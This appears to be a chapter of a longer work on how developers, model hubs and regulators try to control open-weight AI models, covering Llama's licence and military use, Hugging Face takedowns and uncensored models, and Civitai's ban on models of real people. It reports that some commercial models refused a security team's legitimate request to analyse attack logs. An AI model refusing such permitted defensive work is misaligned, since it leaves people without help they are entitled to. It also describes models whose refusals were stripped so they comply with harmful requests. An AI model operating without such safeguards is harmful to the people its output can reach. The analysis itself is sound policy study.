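The invented Enclave, with its sermons and its two or three programmers, would probably not have passed as a research institution in February 2023. After the leak in March, it could have obtained the model without applying. A student without a university post who respected Meta's rules still had to wait for approval, so the approval process then mostly delayed the people least likely to cause trouble.

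In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial as well as research use. People still had to fill in a form and accept a licence, but Meta no longer selected researchers, so the form served mainly to record consent. A model hub can run a similar gate for a developer, with the same weakness.

### The policy attached to Llama 2

Since Meta no longer chose its users, it relied on rules about what they could do. Llama 2's acceptable use policy has four parts. The first forbids using the model to break the law or violate other people's rights, including through violence, terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, malware and some kinds of discrimination. The second forbids activities that risk death or injury, including military use, warfare, espionage, weapons, illegal drugs and promoting self-harm. The third forbids deception, such as fraud, disinformation, defamation and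 passing off the model's output as human work. The fourth requires anyone who builds a product on the model to tell its users about known dangers.

The policy is long but still leaves gaps. The Enclave assistant's attacks on former members would probably break it, as they would BLOOM's licence, but it's less clear whether the policy forbids the assistant's advice that a wife should ask her husband before taking a job. The discrimination rule covers employment, credit, housing and other goods and services, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot's opinion about marriage falls under any of these.

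*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and found 127 different prohibitions. Meta's and Stability AI's policies each had 44, the most among the 12 developers that released their models' weights. Meta was one of only seven developers that banned weapons-related uses and one of only four that banned content promoting eating disorders. It did not ban political campaigning, though nine smaller companies did, and its rules on sexual content covered only prostitution and sexual violence.

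Developers that released their models' weights listed 24.5 prohibitions on average, against 20 for those that kept their models closed, even though they had less control over their models. Klyman suggests that a prohibition may be less of a burden to a developer that cannot enforce it against individuals anyway. He also points out that many of the open developers copied the long standard list in responsible AI licences, and that the average left out open developers with no policy. The count is only a rough guide to strictness, because all 30 policies also ban illegal uses in general.

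The lists also reflect where the developers are based. In their terms of use, Baidu and DeepSeek forbade content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, in wording that follows Chinese government guidance. Meta's policy referred to US arms-export rules.

### How a breach ends the licence

Meta made the policy binding through the Llama 2 licence, which incorporates it by reference. Under the licence, anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts the agreement, whether or not they click a button. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement.

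BLOOM's licence had no term that ended the copyright permission when a user broke its rules, but Meta's licence lets the company terminate the agreement for a breach of any term. The user must then stop using the model and delete it. The Llama 3 licence works the same way, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that it does not say whether a user gets time to fix a breach first.

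It is less clear whether the duty to delete covers derivatives. A copy of the Llama licence reproduced by the security company CrowdStrike says that, as between Meta and the user, the user owns the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. ConductAtlas reads the duty as covering derivatives too. A user could dispute that reading, but it is probably the practical result, because a fine-tuned model consists mostly of Meta's numbers, slightly altered, and its owner can't easily separate the changes from the original.

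Klyman shares Contractor and colleagues' view that such terms deter companies. In a shorter post on the same survey, he adds that most users do not want to generate forbidden content. He is less hopeful about enforcement. In 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users a reason when enforcing them. Those ten included developers that run models on their own servers and can see what users type, whereas Meta has few ways of finding out what someone does with a copy of Llama.

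### A chatbot for the People's Liberation Army

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model for military use. Its main evidence was a June 2024 paper by six authors, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT. They designed it to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They said it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

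Reuters also described a paper by two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker with military business, who had used Llama 2 in work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare, and another paper on police intelligence work.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Another Meta representative called the role of a single, outdated model irrelevant given how heavily China was investing in its own AI. Joelle Pineau, then the company's vice-president for AI research, said that 100,000 records were very little compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

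Pineau's comparison is weak because those trillions of tokens were used in the original training, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning needs far less data. The argument about the model's age is better. A 13-billion-parameter Llama was well behind the best models by late 2024, and Alibaba and other Chinese companies had published capable open-weight models that the PLA could have used instead. Meta's model probably added little to China's military strength. But this argument is about how much harm the breach did, and it would apply equally if Meta's policy had no effect on anyone.

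It is also somewhat unclear which rules the researchers broke. Meta had released two 13-billion-parameter models, one in February 2023 under the research licence and one in July with the acceptable use policy. Reuters described the researchers' model only as an early Llama of that size. If it was the February model, they may have used a leaked copy and never accepted Meta's terms.

### What Meta could have done

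Meta could have declared the licence terminated and told the Academy to delete the model, but it had no technical way to force the deletion and no way to check it. Meta could also have sued in California, whose courts the Llama 2 licence names for disputes. The Academy, as part of a foreign military, might have claimed immunity. Even if Meta had won, a Chinese court would have been unlikely to enforce an American judgment against the PLA.

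The methods that worked against GitHub could not work here because they require a site that holds a copy of the model and whose owner fears liability. The researchers had published a paper about ChatBIT but not the model itself. A model of this size takes up 6.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, so the researchers did not need a hosting company to run it. Meta could have tightened its request form and refused applicants from China, but the weights were already on computers there.

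### The exception for the United States and its allies

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta said it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to companies supporting them. The companies included the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the defence-technology firms Palantir and Anduril. Meta treated this as an exception to its policy and extended similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It named so many partners that it had probably been preparing the change before Reuters published.

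The policy had banned military use by any country. After the exception, an intelligence analyst in Washington could use Llama for much the same work that Meta had just condemned when it was done in Beijing. Supporters can reasonably argue that it matters who uses a weapon and that an American company may prefer its own country's armed forces. But a rule that depends on the user's government is a political choice, and Chinese officers have no more reason to respect it than American officers have to respect DeepSeek's rule about the honour of the Chinese state.

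Months earlier, Klyman had warned that a developer could negotiate private contracts with weapons makers while its public policy still forbade their business, which would mislead regulators and the public about how people used the model. Meta, by contrast, announced its exception. Klyman also mentions that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, reportedly to make it easier to work with armed forces.

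The exception also suggests that the ban had some effect. A large American contractor such as Lockheed Martin has lawyers to check licences and could be sued in the United States for breaching one, so it would have been unwise to build a product on a model whose licence forbade it. Until November 2024, then, the clause probably held back American defence companies, which Meta was willing to supply, but failed to stop the PLA.

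### Finding out about a breach

Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper about it. Academic researchers normally name the model they started from, because others can't judge the result otherwise. Even so, Reuters didn't report on ChatBIT until about five months after the paper.

If the researchers had not named Llama, or had not published, Meta would have had almost no chance of noticing, because ChatBIT did not need to contact Meta's computers and intelligence officers do not post their questions online. The known cases therefore come from people who saw no reason to hide what they were doing, and nobody can estimate from them how many others there are. Bad publicity may make the count even less reliable by giving future military researchers a reason not to mention an American model.

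The Enclave would have even less reason to reveal that it had fine-tuned Llama, because its members would not gain scientific reputation by describing their assistant in a journal.

### Enforcement and licence terms in 2026

Meta may have taken action against a publisher of altered Llama models in May 2026. According to Techyon, a site that summarises online discussions, a small free-software project announced that it had received a legal notice from a firm representing Meta and had removed its Llama derivatives from all the repositories it controlled. AI Productivity also covered the announcement and noted that the legal claims were not fully public. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one side. Meta could have relied on the acceptable use policy, copyright or the licence's rules about using the name "Llama".

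If the project's account is right, the notice had the same strengths and limits as the 2023 notices. It led an identifiable publisher to take down files but did not affect copies others had already downloaded. The project responded by setting up a mirror of its software in Germany and working on ways to distribute models without depending on any single provider.

The Llama licence is still in force. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change in August that only updated the web addresses of the policy and the documentation. But Meta's newer models come with different terms. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first new model in about a year, without publishing the weights. In October it published the weights of a version with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" and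 lets many developers use the model for free. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, though users can undo such training by fine-tuning. Meta also promotes the model as one people can run at home on two desktop Macs.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* on Hugging Face, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which does not restrict how the model is used. The smaller of the two compressed versions is a 17 GB file that fits on a single graphics card and runs without a network connection. Meta recommends that anyone who deploys the model add their own safeguards, but the licence does not require this.

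Competition is one possible explanation for the change. Willison argued in April 2025 that Llama's "janky" licence had become a liability because its restrictions could drive developers to the strong open-weight models now available from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When Muse Glimmer came out, he welcomed its Apache licence as an improvement. Under that licence, if the Academy of Military Science fine-tuned Muse Glimmer for intelligence work, Meta could no longer say that this military use broke its licence.

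## Hugging Face: removals from GPT-4chan in 2022 to uncensored models in 2026

Meta had to ask GitHub and Hugging Face to delete copies of LLaMA because the files were on their servers. A hub can also remove a model without a complaint from its developer, as Hugging Face has done since 2022. Its choices affect many people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the market for open-weight models, counts over 2 million models on the hub and 1.7 billion downloads.

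### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, published a language model that he jokingly called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for far-right hate. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study by Gorwa and Veale (2024) of how hubs police the models they store, reports that he also used the model to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board.

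Kilcher uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where visitors could download them or try the model in a text box on its page. The company had no content policy, but its 2021 terms of service let it remove anything that gave it cause for concern.

People argued about the model publicly on its page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that someone might train and test such a model, but asked why Kilcher had let it post thousands of unfiltered messages. A medical doctor who researches safety added that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, since many teenagers use the forum and nobody had told them about the bot. The doctor wanted Hugging Face to share the model the way medical researchers share sensitive data, with applicants registering, describing their project and signing an agreement before they get access.

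Another user prompted the model four times with harmless tweets and got offensive text three times, including a conspiracy theory about Jews in reply to a sentence about climate change. The user guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bot's posts were toxic, but four attempts are weak evidence for that figure.

Kilcher replied that the experiment had nothing to do with the hub, which only stored the file. He challenged his critics to name a concrete harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words, all of which were freely available.

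Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said he would have tried to discourage it. But after much internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model, provided that Kilcher's page and video warned about its problems and the text box was removed from the page. Delangue argued that researchers could learn from it how a model trained on such posts behaves. It had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, which suggested that something was wrong with the test. He also pointed out that the training data of large language models sometimes includes text from forums like 4chan, so scientists might use GPT-4chan to study the effects and reduce them.

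Kilcher's challenge was fair, because GPT-J and the dataset were both public and someone who knew how to fine-tune could have made a similar model. But most people don't know how, and a finished model spares them the work. His bot had also shown how one person could use the model to flood a forum.

Removing the text box from GPT-4chan's page did little to prevent automated posting. As one user pointed out, a visitor with a text box gets one reply at a time, while someone with the weights can automatically generate and post far more messages. Several users asked Hugging Face to disable the model until it could control access, and one noted that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. The company rushed out a gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, but eventually blocked access completely.

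### Singing models of Xi Jinping

In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models connected with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Those removed in 2023 were voice models that apparently let people make recordings of Xi singing whatever they liked. One model's name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, to whom Xi's critics compare him.

Hugging Face publishes a list of takedown requests from governments and companies. Gorwa and Veale found a partly redacted request, dated 22 August 2023, about one of the Xi models, but none about the other. The published text does not show whether the complaint came from a government, the developer of the underlying software or an ordinary user.

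According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of Hugging Face said it removed one of the models because the licence of the model's underlying voice software forbade political uses and Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonating people without their consent. But 404 Media found that the hub still carried models that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president.

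The rule on impersonation cannot explain the difference, since it applies to Biden as much as to Xi. The licence could explain it only if the Biden models used other software. Hugging Face may also have had a commercial reason to avoid offending Beijing. It had recently confirmed that China was blocking its site and called the block "regrettable". But there is no direct evidence that this influenced the removals, and large platforms often moderate inconsistently without any political motive.

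The licence clause prohibits all "religious and political activities", which is so broad that a congregation using the software to sing hymns would also break it. Such a clause normally matters only if the rights owner enforces it. However, Hugging Face's content policy allows the company to remove anything that violates "an applicable License", and Gorwa and Veale found that it seemed willing to do so without a complaint from the owner. Because the hub can delete its own copy, it avoids the legal problems that make use clauses so hard for developers to enforce.

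It also means Hugging Face may end up enforcing the politics of whoever wrote the licence. For example, the licence of Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, forbids users to break the laws of the People's Republic of China. If activists in Taiwan fine-tuned the model to argue for independence, Hugging Face could cite that clause to remove their version worldwide, even though the activists had broken no local law.

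GitHub handled a similar case differently. In 2021 an industry association in Beijing asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they broke Chinese law by harming "national honor and interest". Two years later Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from European internet addresses, so GitHub had apparently refused to remove them worldwide. Blocking a file only in the country that objects to it cuts off users there, as worldwide removal would, but lets people elsewhere keep using it, in this case for satire.

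### The content policy, the gates and the complaints process

Hugging Face published its first content policy in August 2022, two months after the argument about GPT-4chan. The policy had rules for comments, but on models it only invited feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of restricted content for comments, datasets and models. The list included hate speech, harassment, content that promotes discrimination or demeans people, and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

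Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* put consent at the centre, both over what users see and over how others represent them. Consent is a sensible test for a model of somebody's voice or face, because one can ask that person, but it is less helpful for a model that insults a whole group. All five thousand members of the invented Enclave might consent to an assistant that insults people who leave, but the former members would not.

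Hugging Face's current content policy, which ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans all sexual material involving minors and, more generally, content that breaks the law. The policy also covers non-consensual sexual content and private information published without permission, according to ConductAtlas's summary, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops.

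After reviewing a report, staff can ask the uploader to change the model. They can also take it out of the hub's rankings, label it as not suitable for all audiences, restrict interactions, disable or remove the model, or close the account. The mildest of these measures leave the file on the hub and only make it less conspicuous.

To report a model, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description. Hugging Face's user guide, *Moderation*, warns that this opens a public discussion. The uploader can see the accusation and answer it, as Kilcher did. But a woman who finds a model that makes sexual images of her may not want to say so in front of the people who use it. The company also acts on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), a staff member told the owner of a page that the company had flagged it after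 such a report. The owner could still edit the page, and it would be restored once the owner removed the offending material or added safeguards.

A user who disagrees with a decision can email the company's legal address or go to a certified out-of-court dispute-settlement body. Copyright complaints follow the same notice and counter-notice procedure as Meta's complaints about LLaMA.

Uploaders can gate a model on Hugging Face by requiring people to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download it. Gorwa and Veale give the example of BigCode, whose code-writing model has such a gate. Because the uploader sets the conditions, a gate protects outsiders only if the uploader wants it to.

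Hub staff can judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have actually done with it or what they might do with it. Gorwa and Veale think intention is the easiest for a hub to judge, because staff can often read it in the model's name and description. To learn about actual use, staff need reports from outside, and to learn about possible use, they have to test the model or assess its capabilities in some other way. If the Enclave uploaded its model as a "household assistant", staff would probably have no reason to look at it until a former member got hold of some of its answers and complained. They would notice it much sooner if the description promised help in shaming traitors.

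Transformer asked Hugging Face about models that generate sexual images of celebrities for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and she encouraged people to report any they knew of.

### Australia's rules for model distribution platforms

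Australia was not content to leave such decisions to the hubs. On 22 December 2024 an industry standard under its Online Safety Act came into force with duties for "model distribution platforms". A service falls into this category if one of its purposes is to make machine-learning models available and it lets users upload them. In letters to companies in 2025, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, explained what the standard requires:

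- The platform's terms must oblige account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use an uploaded model to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.
- If the platform learns that someone has used a model in this way, it must take appropriate action.
- It must investigate complaints promptly and tell the complainant the outcome.

GitHub objected that the category did not fit it because it was a place for code, blocked ordinary files above about 100 megabytes and limited the larger files it did accept. eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one of a service's purposes, and that GitHub allowed such uploads even if it was badly suited to them. eSafety was also concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had used to make child abuse material, according to research it cited. The original may no longer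 have been on GitHub, but eSafety believed that the same or nearly the same model was still there.

GitHub's more general objection applies to every hub. It argued that because it did not run the models, it could not detect their misuse or enforce many of the required policies. This is a good argument against a duty to monitor people's computers, but the duty to act on a model starts only when the platform learns of misuse, which it can do through a police report or a complaint.

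In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that their models will produce such material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the terms if it becomes aware of a breach, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

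The regulator's announcement also concerned a company in Britain that ran three of the world's most widely used "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Australians visited the services about 100,000 times a month, and the services had been involved in high-profile cases in Australian schools. The company blocked Australian users after an official warning in September.

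The nudify company kept the model on its own servers, so when it blocked Australian visitors, they immediately lost the tool as well as the website. People in other countries could still use it. Hugging Face stayed open to Australians and changed its rules for everyone. If it deletes a model under those rules, nobody can download it from the hub, but the new terms cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded. Someone using such a copy to create abuse material at home can ignore the terms, and only the criminal law applies to that person directly.

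Few people would defend the material Australia is trying to prevent, though they may disagree about what counts as "pro-terror". But a government could use the same method for other purposes, such as requiring hubs to make uploaders minimise the risk of insults to the head of state, with similar penalties. Hugging Face would then have to apply the rule to all its users, block the models only in that country, or refuse and risk losing access to the country, as it did in China.

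New terms also have little effect if nobody enforces them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, July 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the hub would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. The Australian terms do not cover fake nudes of adults, but Hugging Face's ban on non-consensual sexual content does, and a version of that ban had already existed for three years.

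### Uncensored models and the October removal

Deciding what a hub should do about an uncensored model is harder, because removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to everyone, including criminals and security researchers. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer on 11 November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July. That is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public models on the hub in late November. The count excludes untagged uncensored models and may include several compressed versions of the same model.

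In early October, Hugging Face removed one uncensored model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other uncensored models by the same creator stayed up. Users must accept conditions before downloading one of these, which its creator claims refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models also stayed up, including some that their makers promoted for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and kept the rest.

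The wording of Hugging Face's policy offers a partial explanation. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted by ConductAtlas in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Someone may remove a model's refusals for many reasons, but a name that mentions offensive hacking is fairly good evidence that the model was designed for it. This would explain why Hugging Face left general uncensored models alone, but not why it kept the other models that their makers advertised for attacks, unless nobody had reported them. If staff act mainly on names, an uploader can also avoid removal by choosing a name that doesn't mention hacking.

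The danger of an uncensored model depends on its skill as well as on whether it refuses harmful requests. In September, Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight model from which the removed version derived could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone. Removing refusals gives anyone the use of the skills a model already has, without adding new ones, so it becomes more dangerous as the original models improve.

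Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a large gap between that and a hub that offers the finished product to everybody. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine". The developer also attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of the article. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, especially as nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses, would like researchers to find a way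 to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

Hugging Face has its own reasons to sympathise with the defenders. AI agents broke into its systems earlier in 2026, and its security team asked leading commercial models to analyse the evidence. The models' safeguards blocked the request because the logs contained attack code, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a strong argument for letting defenders run their own models, but a weaker one for uncensored models, because OpenMined does not say the team removed any refusals from GLM-5.2.

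Hugging Face already has models checked for some dangers. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, the regulator's guide to the site, notes that an outside company scans models for malicious code. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models in November 2026 and found five files carrying malware. Scanning can find malware because it is a recognisable piece of a file, but a model's tendency to write ransomware when asked is spread across billions of weights. To detect that, Hugging Face would have to run each model on test questions, which costs far more than scanning. It could afford to do this for the few thousand models with uncensored tags, but it would still have to decide which answers justified removal.

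Nvidia may soon make that decision. On 3 September 2026, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that the chipmaker he runs had agreed to buy the hub for $12.93 billion. He promised that it would remain an open platform with models "from every model builder", and mentioned improvements to safety and model evaluation, but announced no new rules on content. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy by 21 October. The October removal came after the announcement, but nothing connects the two.

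A larger owner may still become more cautious. The maximum Australian penalty is less than 1% of the purchase price and alone would hardly worry Nvidia, but the company depends on governments for export licences and sells to businesses that dislike scandals. Officials and customers therefore have more ways to put pressure on the hub. That could help the victims of abusive models, but also a government that wants a satirical model removed.

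### What became of the copies

Blocking GPT-4chan probably deterred mainly casual users, as takedowns generally do. Before the block, a viewer of Kilcher's video could click a link and have the model within minutes. Afterwards, viewers had to find another copy and trust that nobody had tampered with it, and nobody could use the hub to distribute the model to thousands of new users. Limiting access in this way is worthwhile for a harassment tool, because the harm depends partly on how many people use it.

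The block did not affect the thousand or more downloads already made. One user said in the discussion that he had copied all the files to other sites. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, so a derivative is only 3 GB at 4 bits per parameter and is easy to share.

Fast removal therefore matters a great deal. People had downloaded the five files with malware 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, although two of the files had been up for less than a week. One copy was still available on another hub when Faisal reported the story. Copies can also move from other hubs to Hugging Face. When the image-model hub Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded thousands to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

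People continued to train models on 4chan posts after Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan. A later announcement on Hugging Face, still online in June 2026, presented two such models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their maker trained them mostly on posts from 2023 and asked users to moderate the output before posting it anywhere. Both are larger than GPT-4chan, but they do not replace it because their maker left out /pol/, the board that made it notorious. Their presence is consistent with Hugging Face having objected to what GPT-4chan had learned and how Kilcher had used it, rather than to 4chan as a source.

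Some people are preparing to do without a hub by sharing models over BitTorrent, the file-sharing system through which LLaMA leaked. A file stays available this way only as long as somebody keeps a copy and shares it, so one site's promise of links that "can never be taken down" is too confident. These efforts are still small. A post on a Korean developers' forum in December 2026 described a members-only archive with 33 entries, 23 of them uncensored models. All 30 of the Hugging Face pages from which the files came were still online and had no gate, so anyone could still download the models there.

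## Civitai: payment companies, deleted models and their re-upload

The models of real people that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face in 2025 came from Civitai, a model hub for image generation. Civitai had hosted such models since it opened, although users and journalists complained about the sexual images people made with them. In May 2025 it banned all models of real people, within days of announcing that it would no longer be able to take card payments.

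### Image models and their add-ons

Civitai, a small company from Boise, Idaho, opened its site in late 2022. Each model's page shows large sample images, so visitors can see what the model produces. Gorwa and Veale quote users who preferred Civitai to Hugging Face for this reason. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives the number of registered users as about 3 million in November 2024.

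Few of the files on Civitai are complete models. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 of them and found 9,948 complete image models. The other 221,304 were add-ons, or adapters, which work only together with a complete model. A common kind is the LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the corrected table is

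*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The full table contains *d* × *k* numbers, but the correction needs only *r* × (*d* + *k*). With 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and *r* = 16, the correction needs 32,000 numbers instead of a million. An adapter is therefore quick to download and cheap to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some makers had used as few as 20 pictures of a person to produce an adapter that imitates that person's appearance.

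Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters that Civitai's records marked as imitating a real person, about 15% of all adapters. Hawkins and colleagues searched for the tag "Celebrity" and found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. They also individually examined 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% of which depicted women. Not all the "celebrities" were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

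### Why the earlier rules failed

Civitai published detailed content rules in mid-2023. They prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context" and required clothing that would satisfy a conservative high school. Software scanned every uploaded image. If a user made an image on the site with a model marked as depicting a real person, a human moderator was supposed to check the image before it appeared.

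These rules covered pictures on Civitai's own pages, but most of the harm happened elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model of an actress complied as long as the sample images advertising it were not sexual. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes what he saw in online groups that make sexual images of women without their consent. Although Civitai banned making such images, members downloaded an adapter for a woman's appearance and another for a sexual act from the site, used them together on their own or rented computers, and posted the results on Telegram or pornography sites.

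The site's checks also depended on someone recognising the person shown. Gorwa and Veale note that Civitai seemed to send a model for manual approval only if the uploader had marked it as depicting a real person, which someone planning abuse was unlikely to do. A user complained in *Facial Recognition*, a post on Civitai's feedback board, that people frequently broke the rule and that moderators could miss an image of someone little known outside the English-speaking world.

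Civitai even let people pay for new models through "bounties", which it introduced in late 2023. A user could offer a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, to whoever best fulfilled a request. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties from the following 14 months. They found 323 requests for deepfakes (fake images of real people) or for models to make them, and 290 of these concerned women. Only 24 were sexually explicit, but the rules already prohibited those. Civitai was supposed to show a notice on deepfake requests saying that it allowed only non-sexual images, but the notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests and 58% of the explicit ones.

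Civitai could apparently keep a whole class of models off its site when it chose to, though its success was only partial. It banned models of realistic-looking children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. However, among popular adapters with readable training captions, Wagner and Cetinic found that about 5.6% had captions containing terms that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors.

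### The ban

In the spring of 2025, Civitai changed its rules at the request of a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for other businesses. Civitai did not name the processor. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai banned depictions of several sexual fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. It kept AI models that depict real people but made them harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them.

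The processor stopped serving Civitai anyway. Around 20 May, Civitai announced that it would stop taking card payments on 23 May. After that date, users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

The ban on depicting real people followed on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) covers every model and image based on a real person, whether famous or private, even if the picture is innocent. The ban includes fan art of Indiana Jones because Harrison Ford played him. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue its talks with "specialist payment partners", and it had to complete the change that week.

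Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual sexual images that President Trump had signed a few days earlier, as reasons for the ban. Both laws may well have made payment companies more nervous, but neither required a hub to delete models that people used for fully clothed portraits or set a deadline in the last week of May. The payment partners' conditions explain why the ban was so broad and so rushed.

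### The rush to copy

Civitai let uploaders retrieve their files for "a short period of time" before it deleted them. This was fair to an artist who had made a model of himself and kept no copy, but it also warned everybody else that the models would soon be deleted. Many had already guessed. When Civitai first announced that a processor was demanding changes, users set up a server on the chat service Discord to archive its models, and by 27 May it had more than 100 members. In a Telegram group devoted to non-consensual sexual images, people urged each other to download as many models of real people as they could.

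Maiberg reports that Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than the archivists had expected, and one of them wrote that thousands could no longer be saved. Civitai seems to have hidden these models from the public but not from their uploaders. This prevents other people from making last-minute copies, but an uploader can still post the file elsewhere.

404 Media (2025) found that many Civitai users had moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted sexual content and models of celebrities, again because of payment processors. It described the restriction as temporary.

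Other copies went to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported in July that the hub was storing more than 5,000 models of real people that had once been on Civitai. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the copies found were at most about a tenth of them. The archivists were still adding more, using software that could upload models in batches, and their server now had hundreds of members.

### How journalists found the copies

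The people who re-uploaded these models to Hugging Face gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and the models' pages didn't mention whom they depicted. Searching the site for an actress's name would therefore not have revealed them, and a moderator who looked at such a page would have seen an unlabelled file of model weights.

404 Media identified them by their SHA-256 hashes. Civitai labels each file with this hash, a 256-bit code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same code, whatever their names, and in practice two different files never share one, even if they differ only slightly.

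Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the codes of Civitai's models before the ban. They gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, former address and code. The archivists had built a separate website where people could enter any of these details to find where a copy was stored. The reporter entered the researchers' data there and followed the links to Hugging Face. The archivists had thus hidden the models from anyone searching Hugging Face while keeping them easy to find for people who knew about the website.

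Hugging Face could have used the same list. Comparing the code of each uploaded file with 50,000 known codes takes very little computing power, and nobody has to look at the images a model makes. This would catch exact copies, which is what the archivists were uploading, but not a new model of the same woman or an altered version of the old file.

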